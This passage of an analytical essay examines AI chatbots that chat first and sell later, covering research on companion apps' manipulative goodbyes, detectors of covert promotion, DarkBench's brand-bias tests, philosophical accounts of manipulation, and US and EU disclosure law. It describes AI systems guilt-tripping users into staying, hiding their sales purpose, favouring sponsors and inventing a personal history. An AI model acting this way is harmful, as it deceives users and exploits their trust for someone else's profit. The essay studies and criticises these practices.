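De Freitas and colleagues' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in engagement, refers to the number of messages, which was close to zero after an ordinary goodbye. The extra time users spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the more forceful replies made people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. When the companion pretended to restrain one person, they offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

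The hint kept people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them significantly more likely to want to stop using the app. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to remove it.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared a 5-minute chat with a 15-minute one. The hint worked equally well after both, so it does not seem to depend on rapport. But neither chat was long enough for people to form much of an attachment. Replies that appeal to guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year, and De Freitas and colleagues do not rule this out.

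### Keeping someone talking and selling to them

None of these experiments measured purchases. Keeping a user talking is not the same as selling to them, although it can increase revenue. Longer sessions leave room for more ads, and a user who comes back often is more likely to renew a subscription. But a companion that says "Please don't leave" has not recommended anything, so labelling its message as advertising would be odd. A notice at sign-up that the app sells subscriptions would not tell users that the plea also helps the app make money.

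An upgrade offer in the middle of an emotional conversation is a sales pitch. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint about Replika with the US Federal Trade Commission, alleging that its characters sent blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the paid version, and that they brought up upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. In September 2025, the Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the company behind Character.ai, to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots. These orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

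A user who refuses to upgrade a companion app may lose part of the relationship, or at least may think so, whereas the user in the mattress conversation could refuse the mattress and lose nothing. The seller also controls the companion's behaviour, so it can make the free version colder or cut a conversation short just before offering the paid version. Knowing from the start that the app sells subscriptions gives users limited protection, because they cannot predict how attached they will become.

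### Detecting covert promotion

Most users do not notice steering, as the e-book experiments found, so researchers have tried to detect it automatically. For *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) used a language model to write 630 conversations between chatbots and users ranging from small children to the elderly. In a third of them the user asks for a recommendation, in a third the chatbot introduces a product unprompted, and in a third there is no product. About half of the conversations also use sales tactics such as flattery or pressure. The researchers then tested how often different detectors chose the right category.

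| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given one example of each category | 86.4% |
| Small purpose-built model | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1, given the small model's verdict as a hint | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, no examples | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1, no examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 65.4% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. Three examples raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 21 percentage points, so it probably made many of its errors by misunderstanding the categories. The small model is about 400 megabytes and could run on a user's device, so people could check private conversations without sending them to another company.

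Even the best of these detectors would raise many false alarms if covert pitches are rare. Suppose it catches 86% of them and wrongly flags 14% of other conversations, and 30 in every 1,000 conversations contain a pitch. It would catch about 26 of the 30 but also flag about 136 conversations without a pitch, so only about one warning in six would be correct. Real pitches might also be harder to spot than those in Deol and colleagues' dataset, where a language model wrote both sides of each conversation as instructed.

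The categories leave out an important kind of steering because they depend on whether the user asked for a recommendation, not on whether anyone paid for it. If a chatbot pushes a sponsored book on someone who asked for a novel, that would count as a solicited recommendation. An unpaid suggestion of chamomile tea to someone who can't sleep could count as unsolicited selling. The detector is better suited to the mattress conversation, in which the agent brings up the product unprompted, although it would have to read as far as the pivot.

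*DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test language models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and other language models judge the replies. One kind is brand bias, which means favouring the products of the model's own developer, for example when a user asks which chatbot is best. Kran and colleagues tested models from five companies and found that some favoured their developers' products. *DarkBench* has a separate category for user retention, which covers attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend, so a model can score badly on user retention but not on brand bias.

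*DarkBench* can detect a preference that is built into a model and appears in reply to a direct question. It would miss bias toward an outside sponsor, because it tests for bias toward the developer. It would also miss steering that a business adds through its own instructions, since a model that is neutral in the test may still be biased in that business's app.

An outsider could look for hidden sponsors by asking a deployed chatbot the same question many times and counting the brands it recommends, but a brand that comes up unusually often might just be good. Comparing ChatGPT's answers on accounts with and without ads would test whether showing ads changes the answers, but it would not detect a bias that affected every account. Personalised replies make hidden sponsorship even harder to detect, because test accounts have no history of personal disclosures for a seller to use.

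Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing such systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. An auditor would need the instructions to see whether a business told its chatbot to favour a product or to hide that it was doing so. They would need the logs to see what real users received, including when the pitch came and what users had said before it. They would also need the list of sponsors. Salvi and colleagues needed every transcript, and had to know which books were sponsored, to show that their own chatbots gave more caveats about unsponsored books.

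Some outside checking of ChatGPT's ads has begun, but it mainly serves advertisers. OpenAI is developing trials with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that assess whether ads appear in suitable places for a brand. Their checks can reassure a mattress company that its ad did not appear beside something unpleasant, but users can't use them to judge whether the advice above the ad was independent.

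## When the timing of a pitch is manipulative

Someone who finds out late that she has been confiding in a seller may feel manipulated, but that doesn't prove she was. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, though most distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which forces them. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, last revised March 2026), opens with ten common tactics, including two that a friendly sales agent could use together: charming people into wanting to please you, and exaggerating the advantages of what you want them to choose.

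Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who justifiably manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, so anyone who manipulates needs a justification. If it is manipulative for an agent to disclose late in a conversation that its purpose is to sell something, the seller might still have a justification.

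Four accounts of manipulation apply most directly to the mattress conversation. In the version discussed here, the agent says in its first line that it is software, so only when it discloses its sales purpose varies.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence on people's decisions that they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider the damage to autonomy more serious. On their view, an agent could manipulate a user into buying a good mattress at a fair price.

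The user in the mattress conversation reads every question the agent asks, but she cannot see that they lead to a product on which the operator earns a commission. Because manipulation can use questions asked openly, some philosophers look for the secrecy in the manipulator's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gregory Whitfield, who holds that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny those intentions later. Small talk is well suited to this. If the user asked why the agent wanted to know about her back, it could truthfully answer that back pain keeps people awake.

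Disclosing the commission in the first line means it is no longer secret, but she still doesn't learn that the operator chose the agent's sympathetic manner because it helps sell mattresses. Counting that influence as hidden, as a strict reading would, seems too demanding, because people can usually guess why a seller is friendly, and nobody expects an estate agent to explain why small talk works.

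Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels guilty and cancels her trip. The guilt trip is obvious, but it still seems manipulative. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can reply that the daughter either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted and gave in to a bad reason. This reply is less convincing for charm. A user who buys partly because the agent was nice to her has not been coerced, and she may never have treated its niceness as a reason to buy.

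Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose two users have the same mattress conversation, and one guesses in the fifth turn that a sales pitch is coming. On this view, the agent manipulated only the other user, although the operator treated both alike. Klenk worries that policymakers would then try to make the public more alert and leave the manipulators alone.

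### Mistaken beliefs and misplaced feelings

In 1996, Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that matters less to the decision than other things.

The mattress conversation could go wrong in all of these ways. Until the disclosure, the user probably believes, wrongly, that the agent has no stake in her answers. She may also feel grateful to it, as she would to a friend who had gone to some trouble for her. The agent asks about both her work and her back, but then pursues only the cause it can sell a product for. If worry about work is keeping her awake, the pitch draws her attention away from the real cause. Disclosing the sales purpose early corrects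 her false belief and gives her a reason to suspect that the agent is narrowing her attention, but she still doesn't know what it left out.

Philosophers who accept this kind of account disagree about what counts as a mistake. Some say that manipulators must be trying to cause what they themselves regard as a mistake, while others say that it must actually be a mistake. An operator who sincerely believed that everyone should replace a ten-year-old mattress might be manipulative only on the second view.

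Charm is also a difficult case for this account, because a charming person need not cause any false belief. Yet Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) lists flattery and charm offensives as ordinary examples of manipulation. Noggle's solution is to define manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, a theory restated in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026). When the manipulator uses pressure, the mistake is weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. A user makes this mistake if she thinks she ought to compare prices but buys at once because refusing would feel rude after such a kind conversation. Enjoying the chat and then sensibly replacing a worn-out mattress involves no such mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether manipulative pressure works through weakness of will.

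### Too little deliberation

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation therefore comes in degrees, and Sunstein deliberately leaves the boundary open with the word "sufficiently".

In one of Sunstein's examples, taking people to lunch to put them in a good mood is not manipulation if you don't want to influence their choices. By the same reasoning, small talk such as "How long has it been going on?" is harmless in an app that sells nothing. In the mattress conversation, the operator does want to influence a choice, so it matters how much thought the user gives to the purchase. She has time to think, since nobody hurries her between the pitch and the link. But without the disclosure, she is thinking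 about whether a neutral adviser is right about her mattress, which is the wrong question.

Sunstein suggests that a justified sense of betrayal is often a sign of manipulation. An operator could test for this by imagining that each user will later read the agent's instructions. The instructions would hardly surprise a user who was told about the commission in the first line of the conversation. But a user who was told only beside the purchase link would discover that the operator had planned the questions about her back as preparation for a sale.

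Sunstein also argues that a person's consent can justify manipulation but that transparency cannot. On this view, even a first-line notice that the agent sells things does not justify manipulating the user, because reading it does not mean she has agreed to let the agent's warmth influence her. If she keeps chatting, the operator has weak evidence that she agrees, because she may only want to talk about her sleep.

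### Careless influence

Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether the chosen method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. Someone can manipulate without being aware of this lack of care.

The agent's questions come out differently under this definition. The question about the mattress's age can reveal a reason to buy a new one, and so can the question about her back. "That sounds miserable" reveals no such reason. To judge the sympathy, one would ask whether the designers would have chosen it even if it revealed nothing about whether a user needed a mattress. If they would, because tests showed that it raised sales, it is manipulative. (When Klenk applies a similar test to notifications from the meditation app Headspace, the printed answer is the other way round, which conflicts with the definition and looks like a slip.)

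By this standard, much ordinary selling is manipulative, as Klenk accepts. The definition does not make manipulation wrong, so a further argument has to show which cases are wrong. It also seems to leave a serious gap in an account of selling, because it concerns only reasons in favour of what the manipulator wants. A commission is a reason to doubt the recommendation, so hiding it does not in itself meet the definition.

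### Two cases that divide the accounts

The accounts mostly agree about an agent that hides its commission and pushes an unsuitable mattress. They disagree when only one thing is wrong. In one version of the conversation, the agent discloses the commission in its first line, but the user buys mainly because she has come to like the agent. In another, the agent hides the commission until the purchase link, but the operator chose every question to find out what the user needed, and the mattress suits her.

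| Account | Disclosed at once, but warmth makes the sale | Hidden until the link, but the advice is good |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative, if she can guess what the warmth is for | Manipulative |
| Mistaken beliefs and feelings | Manipulative only if she acts on misplaced gratitude or against her better judgement | Manipulative, because she wrongly believes that the agent has no stake |
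| Too little deliberation | Somewhat manipulative, depending on how much she thinks it over | Somewhat manipulative, because she reasons well without a relevant fact |
| Careless influence | Manipulative, if the designers chose the warmth only to sell | Not manipulative |

Neither the hidden-influence account nor the careless-influence account seems right about both cases. The user whose adviser hid a commission has a complaint even if she sleeps well afterwards, because she could not decide for herself how far to trust the advice. A company that tests which sympathetic tone makes the most money has done something questionable even if it admits that it is selling. These are different faults, and changing the timing of the pitch can correct only the concealment.

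### What a seller owes before the buyer commits

Human salespeople also have to decide how much to volunteer. In *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales* (2001), the philosopher Thomas Carson argues that they should warn customers of hazards, refrain from lying and deception, and answer questions about their products as fully as their time and knowledge allow. They should also not steer anyone towards a purchase they have reason to think will harm the customer. They do not have to volunteer everything a customer might like to know. Carson defends these duties with a version of the golden rule, and stronger considerations can outweigh them.

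On this view, silence about a commission is not always deception. Staff in a mattress shop mislead nobody by not saying that they want to sell mattresses, because customers already assume it. The user of a general chat app has no reason to assume that the agent is selling anything. If the agent keeps asking her sympathetic questions because she will mistake them for disinterested concern, the operator is creating a false impression. Posner (2016), in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, describes much the same behaviour in a manipulator who sees that the other side has a false assumption about a deal and does not correct it, or who takes advantage of people's tendency to draw wrong conclusions.

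Before a user pays, she decides what to tell the agent and then whether to believe it. A seller should disclose each fact before the decision that depends on it. Before she answers questions that help the agent sell, she needs to know that it sells things. If the operator profits from a particular mattress, she needs to know that before she hears the agent recommend it. The price and the return terms can wait until shortly before she pays.

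The philosopher Moti Gorin proposed a norm that supports the same conclusion. As Klenk quotes it, people should not hide an intention from anyone whose own intentions or interests it affects. The operator's intention affects the user's interests as soon as she starts giving answers the agent can use.

### The case for chatting first

Many decent people make small talk with someone they hope to sell something to. A shopkeeper may ask after a customer's family without first mentioning his profit on a loaf of bread, and the customer would find it strange if he did mention it. Someone who dresses up for a job interview also tries to make a good impression without offering a reason. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, argues that manipulation is pervasive but not typically bad. Cohen uses the word broadly, to include the small unspoken efforts that put others at ease, and argues that social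 life depends on them. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and can even be valuable, as in the early stages of romance.

Some customers also want the chat. Extroverts liked Rea more when it made small talk, and a woman lying awake at two in the morning may want company much more than a list of products. The agent doesn't have to tell her anything false. She learns about the commission before she pays, and she can close the app at any time, which is easier than walking out of a shop.

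Early disclosure also has drawbacks. Suppose that only 5 in every 100 conversations about sleep lead to a recommendation. A notice in the first line would tell 95 people about a commission that nobody will earn from them, and it might make a lonely person suspicious of an innocent conversation. It could also deprive people of something useful. Learning early that the loan chatbot was a machine put off most of its customers, although the offer was the same. A user with a sore back and a sagging mattress might likewise read the word "commission", leave or distrust good advice, and go on sleeping badly.

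This last argument is the strongest for anyone who judges actions by their effect on people's welfare. Sunstein accepts that a manipulator who knew everything, made no mistakes and cared only about the other person's welfare would do good. On this view, delay is justified if it helps enough people sleep.

### Objections that earlier disclosure would answer

The argument from courtesy is a better defense of delaying a pitch than of delaying the disclosure that one is selling something. The shopkeeper's customer already knows that the shop sells bread. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a relationship. Those terms are different in a shop than in an app that offers company. Even on Cohen's account, an influence is more manipulative if it lacks transparency or differs from what people would expect in the situation. By that standard,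 small talk from a companion app with an undisclosed commission is more manipulative than the same words in a mattress shop, because the app hides its sales purpose and its users don't expect a pitch.

An operator who chooses an agent's manner for its effect on sales has to justify that choice. A seller could also argue that some influence is unavoidable, because an agent must use some tone of voice and a friendly one is no more artificial than a cold one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview is still not entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

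An agent doesn't need to say anything false, but developers have to make sure it doesn't. SalesAgent, for example, invented a career for itself. Even a truthful agent can rely on the user's false assumption about why it is asking questions.

Promising to tell a user the agent's purpose before she pays protects her money, but not the information she has already shared, which she cannot take back. An operator could reduce the harm by offering, when the sales pitch begins, to delete her answers and not use them. But she would have to trust the operator to do so just after learning that it had kept something from her. Disclosing the purpose at the start would be simpler. This objection matters less if the conversation revealed little about her. If the agent had talked only about the weather, waiting until the pitch to disclose its purpose would have done her almost no harm.

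The argument about useful products is harder to answer, because early disclosure probably would lead some people to turn down a mattress they needed. But the operator is a poor judge of whether they need it. Sunstein, following John Stuart Mill, points out that people generally know their own situation and tastes better than outsiders do, and that a self-interested manipulator deserves particular suspicion. The operator earns the same commission whether or not it is right about her back. The argument would also justify hiding almost any fact customers might overreact to, including a poor safety record. If users distrust a commission more than they should, the operator can give them a reason to trust the recommendation, such as a free trial or a comparison with mattresses that earn it no commission.

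The experiments give this defence only limited support, because the loan customers were reacting to being told they were dealing with a machine, and the sponsorship warning had no significant effect on which e-books people chose.

### Objections to any friendly AI seller

Even if the agent disclosed everything in its first line, other objections would remain, including that the user may feel she owes it something. A shop assistant who spends half an hour with a customer gives up that time, even if the shop pays for it. The agent gives up nothing to listen to her, and running it costs its operator very little. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor would be upset otherwise. They count this as manipulation because the patient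 could refuse, but only awkwardly. A user who buys a mattress to avoid seeming ungrateful is in a similar position, except that nobody will be upset if she refuses.

Telling her that she is talking to a machine should weaken this feeling, since she then knows that nobody went to any trouble. The feeling may persist, though, because people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with one. No experiment has shown that such a feeling leads people to buy from a chatbot, so this objection rests on a plausible guess.

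Another objection is that agents can work at a much larger scale than salespeople. Suppose a sympathetic opening persuades one extra person in 200 to buy. A mattress salesperson who serves 2,000 customers a year would make ten more sales, and might grow uneasy about some of them. An agent that holds ten million conversations would make 50,000 more, with no salesperson present to feel uneasy. Advertising has always worked on this scale, but an advertisement does not ask people about their worries and adapt to the answers. Scale also has one advantage for customers, since a company can correct a single script overnight but could not change the habits of ten thousand salespeople that quickly.

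An operator with many conversations can test a disclosure at each turn and keep the timing that sells most. Software could run these tests automatically and settle on a late disclosure even if nobody intended to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several ways to judge such a system, including calling it manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. This standard seems right for sales agents, because the designers choose what the tests reward.

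Some faults in a pitch lie entirely in what the agent says. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) simulates a home-shopping broadcast and prompts the seller to make buyers feel that this is "a rare opportunity they might miss if they wait". The prompt also asks for a logical reason to buy now, and no one is deceived because the buyers are simulated. But if a real agent invented a shortage to create that feeling, it would mislead people just as much after a full disclosure as before one.

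### Four disclosure schedules compared

The table applies three of the accounts to the mattress conversation, with the sales-purpose disclosure at four different points.

| When the agent discloses its sales purpose | Hidden influence | Mistaken beliefs and feelings | Too little deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Satisfied, if she can guess what the friendliness is for | Mostly satisfied, though misplaced gratitude or attention may remain | Mostly satisfied, unless the warmth takes the place of thought |
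| Pivot | Satisfied for the recommendation, but not for the six questions before it | Partly satisfied, because the correction comes before the recommendation but after her answers | Satisfied for the purchase, but not for her decision to confide |
| Purchase link | Not satisfied while she forms her opinion | Not satisfied, unless she goes back and revises what she believed | Barely satisfied, because she can reconsider but has probably made up her mind |
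| Never | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

Under the careless-influence account, the answer is the same for all four schedules because it depends on why the designers chose the agent's method. An operator therefore cannot satisfy all four accounts just by moving the disclosure. It also has to give the chat a purpose other than making the customer more receptive to the pitch.

In the mattress conversation, it would be best for the agent to make a disclosure in the first line and another at the pivot. It could begin by saying that it is an AI, that it is happy to talk, and that its operator earns a commission on some of the products it recommends. This takes one sentence, and the next can offer sympathy. Disclosing at the pivot alone would be defensible only if the earlier talk gave the seller nothing useful. Waiting until the purchase link is hard to defend, because the operator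 could disclose the same fact one turn earlier and lose nothing except, perhaps, some sales.

When the agent moves from small talk to a sales pitch, it should make its offer openly. It could mention that an old mattress is one possible cause of bad sleep, that worry about work is another, and that it earns a commission if the user buys a mattress through its link. It could then ask whether she would like a recommendation, and whether it may use what she has told it about her back. A developer who adopted this design would have to stop rewarding agents for starting a pitch without announcing it.

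The operator should also judge the small talk by whether people value it, including those who never buy anything. If the user declines the recommendation, the agent should go back to talking about her sleep as warmly as before and not mention mattresses again unless she brings them up.

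## What the law requires a seller to say, and when

An operator that doesn't mention its commission until it shows the purchase link may also be breaking the law. No statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom deals specifically with agents that chat first and sell later. They fall under general laws against deceiving customers and, in some places, newer chatbot laws, most of which require only that customers be told they are talking to a machine. Exact rules about when a seller must disclose its sales purpose exist mainly for telephone calls and doorstep visits.

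### The salesman at the door

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, said in 1983 that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

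In a 1984 case about tractors made by International Harvester, the FTC decided that a seller who stays silent has not deceived anyone if the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. But the agent in the mattress conversation does more than stay silent, because its sympathetic questions suggest that it is asking out of concern, which is at most partly true.

Courts have also held that a seller can break the law by using deception to get the first contact, even if the customer learns the truth before buying. Lawyers call this deception a door opener, and several leading cases involve encyclopedias. In *Crowell Collier Publishing Co* (1966), a New York publisher's salesmen had pretended to be conducting a survey, and the FTC's order required them to disclose at the first contact that they were selling encyclopedias. A fake survey has much the same effect as the questions about sleep,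 since people answer without knowing that a seller wants the information.

An administrative law judge found that Encyclopaedia Britannica's salesmen also disguised the purpose of their first contact to get into people's homes "not in the role of a salesman", according to the findings reproduced on vLex. The FTC ordered the company to have its salesmen present a card disclosing why they had come, and let the householder read it at the door before starting any sales presentation. The judge expected the card to prevent deception both in arranging appointments and in getting through the door, according to the court opinion on Justia. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the requirement in 1979, with one judge dissenting.

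The FTC's *Synopsis of Federal Trade Commission Decisions Concerning Sales of Merchandise or Services* states that a salesman may not misrepresent "his purpose in contacting a prospective customer". The FTC can seek fines from a company that knew of such a decision and did what it prohibited anyway.

The doctrine could apply to a chat app because it is not limited to door-to-door sales. But Britannica's salesmen knocked on people's doors, whereas the user in the mattress conversation opened the app and wrote first. The FTC would have a strong case if the operator had advertised the app as a friend for sleepless people while running it mainly to sell mattresses, because the advertising would be the deceptive first contact. Its case would be weaker against a general chat app that occasionally earns a commission.

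### Rules for telephone calls

US law is more exact about the timing of disclosure in sales calls. Congress told the FTC to require telemarketers to disclose promptly and clearly that they are calling to sell something, according to a 2003 FTC notice. The resulting Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a company that calls a consumer to promptly identify the seller, say that the call is a sales call and describe what is for sale, according to Mondaq's *Telemarketing Disclosure Compliance Guide*.

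The FTC interprets "promptly" as before the caller gives any substantive information about the product. Its guidance for businesses gives the example of a company that phones customers to ask whether they are satisfied with an earlier purchase, and plans to make a sales presentation to those who are. The caller must disclose the sales purpose before asking about satisfaction, even though some of the calls will end without a pitch. If the company doesn't plan to sell anything on any of the calls, it doesn't have to make the disclosure.

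By this standard, a voice agent that phoned the user to ask how she was sleeping would have to say that it was selling something before it asked about her back. It could still say hello and ask how she was. The rule doesn't cover the same questions in a text chat, because its definition of telemarketing covers campaigns that use "one or more telephones" and involve more than one interstate call. The FTC (2009) used the same definition in an enforcement order. The duty to disclose promptly also applies mostly to calls that the seller makes, and here the user started the conversation.

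The rule doesn't require sellers to disclose that the speaker is a machine. In 2024, a separate agency, the Federal Communications Commission, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls. Companies therefore generally need a person's consent before using one to make a sales call, but the ruling did not in itself require them to disclose that the voice is artificial.

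The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule also gives doorstep buyers in the United States three business days to cancel many purchases. It doesn't cover purchases made entirely online, such as a mattress bought through a link in a chat.

### Advertising inside a conversation

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) applies the law on deception to promotional messages that companies present as non-commercial, such as an online advertisement that looks like a news article. When it announced the policy, the FTC restated its principle that consumers should be able to identify advertising as advertising. The policy explains how the FTC applies Section 5 and is not a separate law, so the penalties are the same.

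The policy follows the same reasoning as the encyclopedia cases. If people would have ignored a message had they known it was an advertisement, labelling it after they have read it is too late. The recommendation in the mattress conversation resembles advice, just as some advertisements resemble news, so the policy would support disclosing the commission no later than the pivot. It is less clear whether the policy covers the six earlier turns, because a question about bedtime doesn't promote anything.

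The FTC's Endorsement Guides apply more directly to the commission. Someone who recommends a product must disclose any financial connection to the seller that people would not expect and that would affect how they judge the recommendation. The FTC advises publishers who earn commissions from links to put the disclosure close to the recommendation, so that readers see both at once. A notice in the app's terms of service would not be enough. If the agent claimed to be a customer who had slept on the mattress, it might also break a 2024 FTC rule against fake reviews and testimonials, which carries fines even for a first violation.

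### State laws on bots

California was the first state to pass a law on bots that sell things, and it took effect in July 2019. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bars anyone from using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of the conversation to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, as Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) explains, so it covers text chat.

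Schwartz (2019), a lawyer, pointed out significant limitations in the law. A prosecutor has to show that the operator intended to mislead people about the bot's identity in order to deceive them about what the bot was telling them. An operator that merely left users to work out for themselves what they were talking to might escape liability. The law also protects anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot. The mattress agent would comply if it did so in its first line, even if it never mentioned the commission. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

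A 2025 Maine law requires a business that uses a chatbot in trade to tell consumers clearly that they are not dealing with a human, if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. The state doesn't have to prove that the business intended to deceive anyone. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers generally has to disclose it only if someone clearly asks.

Utah also has one of the few laws that address selling in sympathetic conversations. Since May 2025, a mental health chatbot there may not advertise a product in a conversation unless it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The operator may not use what a person tells the chatbot to decide which product to advertise or how to present it. A chatbot covered by this law could not pitch a mattress because a person had mentioned back pain, whatever it had disclosed beforehand. But the law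 covers only chatbots that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, which probably excludes a general chat app.

Other states have concentrated on companion chatbots. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve had passed laws about them by September 2026, and those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. The other nine take effect in 2027. New York's law requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. It requires this at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's law requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human.

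Both states exempt chatbots that companies use only for customer service. The laws therefore do not cover a mattress shop's assistant, but they probably cover an app that offers companionship and remembers its users. The exemption is sensible for the requirement to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, since people are more likely to become attached to a companion. But neither law requires a companion app to disclose that it earns commissions.

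Several states are adding protections for children. From January 2027, New York will prohibit a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots when they talk to under-18s (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). California's SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, will make operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* notes that California's new requirements include restrictions on advertising. More state laws are likely, since legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

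### Commercial intent in European law

The European Union's most exact rule also covers telephone calls. Under Article 8(5) of the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader who calls a consumer to conclude a contract must disclose who is calling and the commercial purpose of the call "at the beginning of the conversation". This leaves less room for small talk than the American requirement to disclose "promptly". The European rule doesn't cover text chat, even when the agent sends the first message.

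Amendments to the directive took effect on 19 June 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), they require traders to give consumers an electronic way to withdraw from contracts made online, and set new rules for financial services sold at a distance. A consumer discussing a financial service with a chatbot can now ask for a human before signing, but no such right applies across all sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. The amendments did not extend Article 8(5) to text.

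The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers every medium. Under Article 7(2), a trader misleads consumers if it fails to identify a practice's commercial intent, the intent isn't apparent from context, and the failure is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Providing important information in an "untimely" manner also counts as an omission. A general chat app can't rely on context to make its commercial intent apparent the way a mattress shop can.

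The timing therefore depends largely on what counts as a transactional decision. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the term includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as whether to enter a shop. Clicking a purchase link would almost certainly qualify. Answering a question about back pain is harder to classify, since the user has not yet shown any interest in buying a mattress. If it did qualify, disclosing the sales purpose only when the agent starts selling would be too late, much as it could be under the American first-contact doctrine.

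Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show any effect on the consumer's decision. Point 22 prohibits traders from falsely claiming or creating the impression that they are not acting for business purposes. An agent would clearly risk breaching this rule if a user asked whether it was trying to sell her something and it answered that it only wanted to help. A friendly manner alone is less certain to create that impression, because the user knows that a company runs the app.

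Data protection law covers the information people disclose before they know about the sale, which the experiments on timing mostly left out. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to tell people, when it collects their personal data from them, what it will use the data for. If the operator plans to use answers about sleep and back pain to recommend products, it must say so before or when the agent asks. Such answers may also count as health data, for which the operator would normally need explicit consent. Many companies put this information in a privacy notice that few people read, so the user could have received it without learning why the agent was asking about her back.

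EU law gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. In 2019, the Court of Justice held that this right still applies to a mattress after the buyer has removed its protective film.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must be told no later than their first interaction, so waiting until the agent moves from small talk to a sales pitch would be too late. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An operator that builds its agent on another company's model and offers it under its own name will usually count as the agent's provider.

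The exception for obvious cases may cover many shopping assistants, since nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI even without a label. Relying on the exception would be risky for a voice agent or a companion with a human name.

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but it doesn't require disclosure. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An unsuitable mattress probably wouldn't significantly harm most buyers, but a loan they couldn't repay might. The Act's recitals also exclude common and legitimate advertising that complies with other laws. Article 5 therefore covers much less than the philosophical accounts count as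 manipulation.

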